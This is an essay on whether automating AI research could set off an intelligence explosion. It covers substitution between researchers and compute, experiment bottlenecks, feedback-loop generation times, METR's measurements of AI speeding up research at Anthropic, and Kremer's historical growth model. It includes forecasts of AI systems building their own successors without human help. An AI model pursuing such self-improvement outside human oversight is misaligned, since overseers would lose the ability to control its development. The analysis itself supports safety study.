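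- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)·λ must exceed β. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, r must be above 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill would cut their estimates of r to a third.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company they estimated the number of staff, wages, research compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, then measured how the mix changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

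One estimate treats raw compute as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs, on the theory that bigger models need bigger tests. The two estimates contradict each other, and still do in most of the checks.

| Data used | σ for raw compute | σ for full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
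| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinkers are useless without more experiments. The estimate for raw compute is also uncertain. With different compute prices it falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes the threshold.

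The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of computation halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by giving each researcher eight times as much compute. It now spends four times as much on compute per researcher. This large shift towards the cheaper input makes compute look like a good substitute for people. But suppose the company's largest training runs have also become eight times as big. A full-scale experiment then costs four times as much, because it needs eight times the compute at half the price, and each researcher still has compute for the same number of these experiments. The company has kept buying them despite the higher price, which suggests that its researchers can't do without them.

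Another weakness of the second estimate is that it assumes each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research each year, so they based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption gives every company the same number of possible full-scale experiments every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

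Researchers also disagree about how better software affects experiments. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a system of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many such systems. Thinking and testing then grow together, and r above 1 is enough for acceleration even if the two are complements. In the version with full-scale experiments, this advantage disappears because the new method also makes the largest training runs more powerful, and the tests have to match that scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. To learn more, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

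A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when machine thinking can replace human thinking but leaves limits on compute for experiments to future research.

### How much compute goes to experiments

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, about 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, models that were never released and other research.

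So OpenAI spent over nine times as much on this other work as on its final runs. This is evidence that experiments are valuable, because a company that could replace them cheaply with thought would have a strong reason to do so. But researchers were expensive and scarce in 2024, so we can't infer from these budgets what a company would do if expert thinking became nearly free.

Digital researchers also need chips, and so do the experiments they propose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been below 1 per cent at the start. If it kept growing, agents would eventually take chips away from experiments, unless the supply of chips grew quickly enough for both.

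### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments are most expensive when an idea shows its value only in a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find what had made language models, by an earlier estimate, 22,000 times as efficient to train in 2023 as in 2012. They trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, well short of the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

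Gundlach and colleagues found the missing efficiency when they increased the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly low standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that Transformers built by the rules of 2020 would have a 352-fold advantage at the computing budgets of 2023.

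They found one other improvement that grows with scale, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text, which added a factor of 3.7. In total they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or almost 12 doublings, and these two improvements supplied about 10 of them. They estimated that at a small computing budget, all the progress in algorithms might amount to only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

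These figures are based on models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while the largest models of 2023 had many billions. A small error in the trend would change the figure of 352 considerably, but the two improvements would still account for most of the measured progress if the difference in trends were 25 per cent larger or smaller.

If the number of chips stopped growing, a laboratory would lose the extra benefit that existing methods give as models grow. Past efficiency gains therefore overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, and so do the estimates of r that rely on them. Software progress could still continue. A laboratory with an enormous fixed stock of chips would get the full large-scale advantage of any new design as soon as it adopted it. Recognising that design in a small test would be harder, because there it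 might perform only slightly better than existing designs, or even worse.

### A factory step that never gets faster

Time can be a bottleneck even when compute is plentiful. In Yudkowsky's four-year series, every part of a doubling speeds up with the researchers' thoughts. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes two years, made up of 18 months of design and six months of manufacture that nobody can shorten. Design time halves with each generation of computers. After n doublings, the time that has passed is

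0.5·n + 3·(1 − 2^(−n)) years.

| Doublings completed | Years in the original series | Years with fixed manufacture | Length of the next doubling with fixed manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 months |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 months |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 10.5 months |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 6.6 months |
| 10 | almost 4 | 8.0 | 6.0 months |
| 20 | almost 4 | 13.0 | 6.0 months |

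The two columns of years are similar for the first three doublings, so an observer in the third year could hardly tell which process was happening. At the end of the fourth year, the original series reaches infinity, while the computers with fixed manufacture are four times as fast as at the start. Their growth then settles into exponential growth, with one doubling every six months. After eight years, they are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, compared with 16 times at the human designers' old pace.

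After ten doublings, the designers in this example do 18 months of thinking in about 13 hours and then wait half a year for the factory. They would surely use that time to improve the design further. If each production run could bring more than one doubling, growth would not have to settle at an exponential.

### Generation time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out how growth depends on the generation time, which is the time for one trip round the feedback loop. Models built on continuous equations leave it out because they assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In a real loop, improvements arrive in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the howl of feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Steps that short hardly matter, but a step in AI research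 can take months.

Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date only if the improvements add up without bound and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on meet the condition on time because they add up to one year. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet the condition because their sum grows without limit. About 12,000 of these generations fit into the first ten years. Only a finite number fit before any given date, so the total improvement by then is finite, however large each finite improvement is.

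The condition on improvements is much easier to meet, because they can shrink as long as their total has no limit. If the generations arrive fast enough, it is sufficient for the first to add 1 to the machine's ability, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A finite-time singularity therefore depends mainly on shortening the loop, and large gains per generation cannot make up for a loop that stays too long.

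Growth can still be faster than any exponential when each generation takes a minimum amount of time. Suppose each generation raises a machine's ability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. At six months per generation, this takes two and a half years. If ability instead grew continuously at a rate of A², it would reach infinity in a finite time, but with separate generations it is finite at every date.

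Ord also gives a continuous equation with this intermediate kind of growth:

dA/dt = A·log A

Its solution is the starting value of A raised to the power e^t. With time in years and a starting value of 2, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Mathematicians call this double-exponential growth, because the number of doublings grows exponentially. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested this form in 2003 and considered it more plausible than equations that lead to a singularity. Ord suggests that it might arise if A is the number of AI researchers. Each might pick up ideas from the others and so become slightly more productive as the community grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A.

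Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date is a rare intermediate case among continuous equations. Ord shows that it becomes the usual form of faster-than-exponential growth when each step of improvement takes at least some minimum time. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after and so on, its doubling time would shrink towards zero, but the measure would still be finite at every date.

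Ord thinks that a real intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

0. People do the research, and progress is exponential.
1. Machines take over more of the work and shorten the loop, so the growth rate rises from its human level to a much higher one.
2. The loop can get no shorter. If each round still improves the machines by about the same percentage, growth is exponential again, only faster.
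3. The machines approach some limit on their ability, and growth levels off.

On this path, growth is faster than exponential only in phase 1, and how much it speeds up depends on how much shorter the loop can become. If one round took a year under human researchers and a month under machines, with the same improvement per round, progress would end up 12 times as fast. The weak point is the assumption that every round brings the same percentage improvement. Ord finds it plausible but gives no measurement to support it. If the improvement per round kept growing, phase 2 would be faster than exponential too.

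### How long one round takes now

The time needed for one round varies enormously with what the researchers are trying to improve.

| Improvement | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Better instructions and tools around an existing model | seconds or more |
| Training a new leading model | about three months or more |
| Designing an advanced chip | usually two to three years |
| Building a chip factory | about three to four years |
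| Replacing the technology that prints the finest circuits | decades |

Ord gives the first and last of these figures. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the training time in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They point out that training is only the longest single step, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such steps will slow research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days to train in 2024, on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

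Chip design can go faster than the table suggests. Google designed, made and installed its first AI chip in 15 months and began using it in 2015. Making chips from a finished design takes a few months, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. New factories take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. A new chip design does not always need a new factory, so the time needed to build factories limits the number of chips and the technology for making them more than it limits their design.

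AI has shortened parts of model training and chip design. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found better algorithms and cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. That saves less than a day on a 90-day run, and it would take 69 such savings to halve the time. Google's AlphaChip arranges the components of a chip within hours, which takes engineers weeks or months. Outside researchers have disputed how its layouts compare with those of other methods, and layout is only one stage of a design process that still takes years. There is no comparable example in factory construction. Much of that work consists of pouring concrete, installing delicate machines and adjusting them until few chips come out faulty, and faster thinking helps with only part of it.

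A calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how much training time could matter. It uses estimates of λ and β for three fields of AI and assumes that machines do all the research and that no other bottleneck appears. Under these assumptions, software efficiency doubles in the first 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and software efficiency doubles in about two weeks.

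But the third doubling in this sequence takes only 2.6 months, less than a training run. If every doubling required a new three-month run, progress could never exceed one and a half times its starting speed. Reaching ten times the starting speed with three-month runs would require each new model to be almost seven doublings, or about 100 times, better than the last. Otherwise researchers would have to shorten the runs or improve their models without new runs.

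### Ways to need fewer or shorter tests

Digital researchers could make better use of each experiment. In some situations, AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, according to Chan and colleagues. If one tested idea in ten works now, perfect predictions would make each experiment ten times as productive. Better selection could not raise productivity beyond that, so further gains would have to come from more valuable ideas.

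Laboratories also waste compute. Denain and Wu assume that the first and largest stage of a final training run uses 15 to 35 per cent of what its chips could do in theory. Experiments tend to use a smaller share, because chips sit idle between runs or while someone looks for a mistake. AI researchers working around the clock could reduce this idle time. But even perfect use of the chips would make the first stage of a final run only three to seven times as productive, and a company can make this gain, too, only once.

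Smaller tests are more promising, because if an experiment at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand of them for the price of one large test. Gundlach and colleagues showed that this can work in principle when they trained small models and found that the advantage of Transformers grows with scale, although they already knew to look for it.

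Small experiments can also mislead, as they did with the rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. Researchers at OpenAI derived the first version in 2020, largely from small models, and it favoured models that were too big for the amount of text. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022. At 2023 computing budgets, following the old rule would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the computation. Later researchers traced part of the error to the small size of the original experiments. Digital researchers might have found the mistake sooner by checking the analysis, since some of its causes were visible without a larger run.

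Even a thousandfold saving only postpones the bottleneck if tests must keep growing with the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed saving changes the number of experiments a company can run but not the conditions for an explosion. To escape the limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests as the number of researchers grew. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such predictions, but nobody knows how far.

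Training runs could become shorter as software improves, a possibility Ord takes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose each generation makes training twice as efficient and splits the gain equally between a better model and a shorter run. If the first run takes 90 days, the next takes 64, then 45, then 32, and all later runs would finish within about ten months of the start of the first. This would meet Ord's condition on time, but he expects the runs to reach a minimum length in practice. Each step of training starts from the result of the one before, so adding chips or using them better cannot shorten a run indefinitely.

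Some improvements don't require training a new model. Developers can give an existing model a further, shorter round of training, or better tools and instructions. These changes take little time and compute to test, but Ord doubts that they could sustain an explosion alone. A model that keeps rewriting its own instructions will probably soon reach the limit of what better instructions can achieve.

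Cunningham and colleagues show how rapid progress of this kind can stall. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half its computing, and machines can quickly improve only one. Making that process a thousand times as efficient makes the whole system only about twice as efficient, because the other process still needs as much computing as before. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making an existing model run faster, and less with new designs, which take many resources to test. A laboratory's progress could then speed up for a while, but slow once most of the remaining improvements required such tests.

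## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI helps researchers get more done, and fairly good evidence that AI systems were improving faster than two years earlier. It was much less clear that progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory stopped hiring and buying chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

It is easy to confuse the claims that AI makes researchers more productive, that it speeds up progress, and that progress will keep accelerating. Researchers could get twice as much done while progress kept its old pace, because ideas had become harder to find. Progress could also speed up because companies had bought more chips. Even if AI did cause a speed-up, progress could then settle at a new constant rate.

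### What researchers gain from AI

The best-known controlled trial, from early 2025, is already old. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced open-source programmers real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but Kwa (2026) reports that it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent.

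The models were far weaker then, and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with them, so we can't infer much about 2026 from that result. The gap of 40 percentage points between the programmers' own estimates and the measured effect matters more, because most later figures are also people's own estimates. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but programmers have become so reluctant to work without AI that, according to Kwa, METR can no longer measure the gain this way.

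METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI let them do their tasks three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. The two answers can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive data display that would once have taken days, though the project hardly needs it.

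Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a spring 2026 poll of 130 of them, the typical answer was about fourfold. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about risk. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by November staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from unreleased models.

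Counts of finished code don't depend on anyone's impressions. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in 2026 that the company merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2021–2024. Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, estimated the effect on research by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. In the simplest model, their research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

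This result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work:

| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 per cent | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so eight times as much code means coding has become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount. The eightfold increase also rules out the extreme case where every extra piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, because code output could then at most have doubled.

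However, all of this assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. In the early 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code rose only 4.4-fold. Kwa also built a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and with this correction it gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful. For example, people at METR now redo a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it.

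Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses weights suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights, if each researcher gets 2.5 times as much done, progress becomes 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. For progress to be twice as fast, each researcher would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

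OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that runs coding agents is good evidence that it finds the agents useful. But the increase measures what goes into research, and each added agent might achieve less than the last. METR saw this happen in July 2026 when it asked agents to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent they cut from the training time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents made their first cuts cheaply but had almost stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run.

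Agents may be getting better at choosing what to try. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

### Whether progress has become faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside examination of a leading laboratory. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

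The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines a model's scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

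The estimate depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it was about 1.7 with only Anthropic's public models. METR got 1.4 with models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

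METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If the rate of progress has doubled, this means it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks that other causes probably mattered in late 2025, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

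Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers speed up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the assessment's most important finding on whether the loop can keep strengthening, and readers have to take it largely on trust.

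Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Chips also contribute to that progress, so she estimated that software would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers would have to be getting four to nine times as much done, which is the square of the software speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she put the increase at roughly ten times.

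Her figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate for the spring. A 2.5-fold gain per researcher would make software progress 1.7 times as fast, and if software supplies half of all progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa counted only the help from coding agents, and Anthropic has had better models since. Even so, either researchers' gains grew about fourfold in a few months or AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks. The staff's 12-fold figure agrees with Cotra's, but self-reports are weak evidence.

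### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a figure above 2 considered plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold of 2, though it agreed that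 the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Early in November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it. The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, and published no new measurement with the announcement.

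### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR also measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with slightly more than six months from 2019 to 2025. The previous version of METR's chart already had a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so most of this speed-up is not recent.

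The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

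Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The best systems had passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025, so this easier range can't explain their fast progress since then.

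The results are worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers. Choosing a research direction is more like designing a test than fixing a program. If people must keep making that choice at human speed, that limits how far the loop can speed up.

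### Whether the loop could sustain itself

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop met their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is

r × u × a > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a is how strongly the index responds to more efficient training. Training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. With a set to 6.5, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

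They had almost no direct evidence for u, so they worked out how large it would have to be. With r at 1 and a at 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that an improvement of one point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. If switching to it raised research effort by 15 per cent, training would eventually become about 15 per cent more efficient, which would add roughly one more point without more people or chips.

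To estimate the actual value, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped programmers at all. The newer model scores 16 points more. If researchers' productivity quadrupled over the same period, as Anthropic's staff reported, then

u = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent a point. To average 15 per cent, the gain over 16 points would have had to be almost 12-fold.

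A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With u at 0.087, the product is about 0.56, so each point gained leads to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32 and so on, for a total of about 2.3. If the numbers of people and chips kept growing at their usual rates, progress would settle at about 2.3 times the pace it would have had without the loop. METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain its own acceleration.

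The comparison of 9 with 15 per cent is uncertain, however, because the threshold depends on how fast training efficiency has grown, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list for this vary widely. The table below keeps their other numbers fixed.

| Yearly growth in training efficiency | r | Threshold for u |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
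| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (all stages, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the tenfold figure, 9 per cent is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and applies to people's work, not to research as a whole. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a fourfold gain for researchers raises research effort about 2.1-fold, or less than 5 per cent a point. Compute for coding agents is also growing rapidly, so research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

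u may also have risen recently, which an average would not show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, u was 6 per cent at first and is 17 per cent now, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably increasing. Their data also mix two models, since the gains staff reported come from the safety documentation for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

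The value of 6.5 for a describes what happens when companies use more compute for training, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect. This assumption is doubtful because Gundlach and colleagues found that the main algorithmic improvements work best at large scale. But researchers may have found such algorithms because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of new chips stopped, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs.

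Changing any one of several inputs within the range of existing evidence can reverse the result, so the calculation doesn't show that the loop is safely below the threshold. A trial measuring how much more researchers achieve with a slightly better model would help most, because u is the least certain of the three numbers.

### Forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. They estimated the probability that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report median estimates of 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters.

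Those probabilities now look low. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so if METR is right about Anthropic, the growth rate of effective compute there about doubled within little more than a year of the forecasts. But that is still less than a tripling, it covers only one company, and it is based on tests where the best models already score close to the maximum.

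Individual forecasters expect more. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra wrote after METR's assessment that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues leaves open whether it does.

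Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, the best public models reached 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR had made the tasks harder by then.

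## Economic history, when more output meant more people

Measurements of AI research cover only a few years, but estimates of population and output go back thousands of years. They suggest that both grew faster and faster long before computers existed. *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

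Some economists explain the acceleration by a feedback loop between population and ideas. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming again, so the number of inventors grew along with output. The loop broke when parents began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

### From food to people to ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this loop from one formula and two assumptions. The formula is

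Y = A·N^α·T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, N is the number of people and T is the fixed amount of land. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less output than the last. If α is two-thirds, twice as many people produce only 59 per cent more.

Kremer's first assumption, taken from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income per person rises above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back. Y/N therefore stays constant, which makes A proportional to N^(1−α). If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology feeds 3 per cent more people.

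The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

(dA/dt)/A = g·N

The constant g measures how inventive each person is. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms,

dN/dt = (g/(1−α))·N²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, in which doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. Growth this fast requires both that more people improve technology faster and that better technology supports more people. If the population had stayed the same size, its inventors would have improved technology at a constant percentage rate. The population would have grown exponentially if technology had improved at a constant percentage rate regardless of how many people there were.

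The loop can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. If Jones's research equation replaces the second assumption, growth is faster than exponential when the returns to research, r, exceed 1 − α, which is about a third. This threshold is lower than the 1 required for digital workers on a fixed stock of chips, because each 1 per cent gain in farming productivity fed 3 per cent more people. The estimates for the American economy, 0.25 to 0.32, are just below a third. But if people also build more tools and buildings as output grows, the threshold falls to land's share of production. Kremer uses a tenth as an example, and the American estimates are well above that.

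### Kremer's data and tests

Kremer compiled 37 estimates of world population growth, starting in 1 million BC. He found that annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table compares some of his data with that rule.

| Year | Population | Actual yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth by Kremer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.005 per cent | 0.002 per cent |
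| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06 per cent | 0.09 per cent |
| 1300 | 360 million | −0.03 per cent | 0.19 per cent |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25 per cent | 0.22 per cent |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58 per cent | 0.47 per cent |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83 per cent | 0.85 per cent |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

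The rule works well from 1500 to 1960. It misses the Black Death, as any smooth curve would, and it is wrong by a factor of five for 1000 BC. When Kremer estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4. If population had followed his rule after 1960, it would have become infinite around 2023, close to von Foerster's date of 2026.

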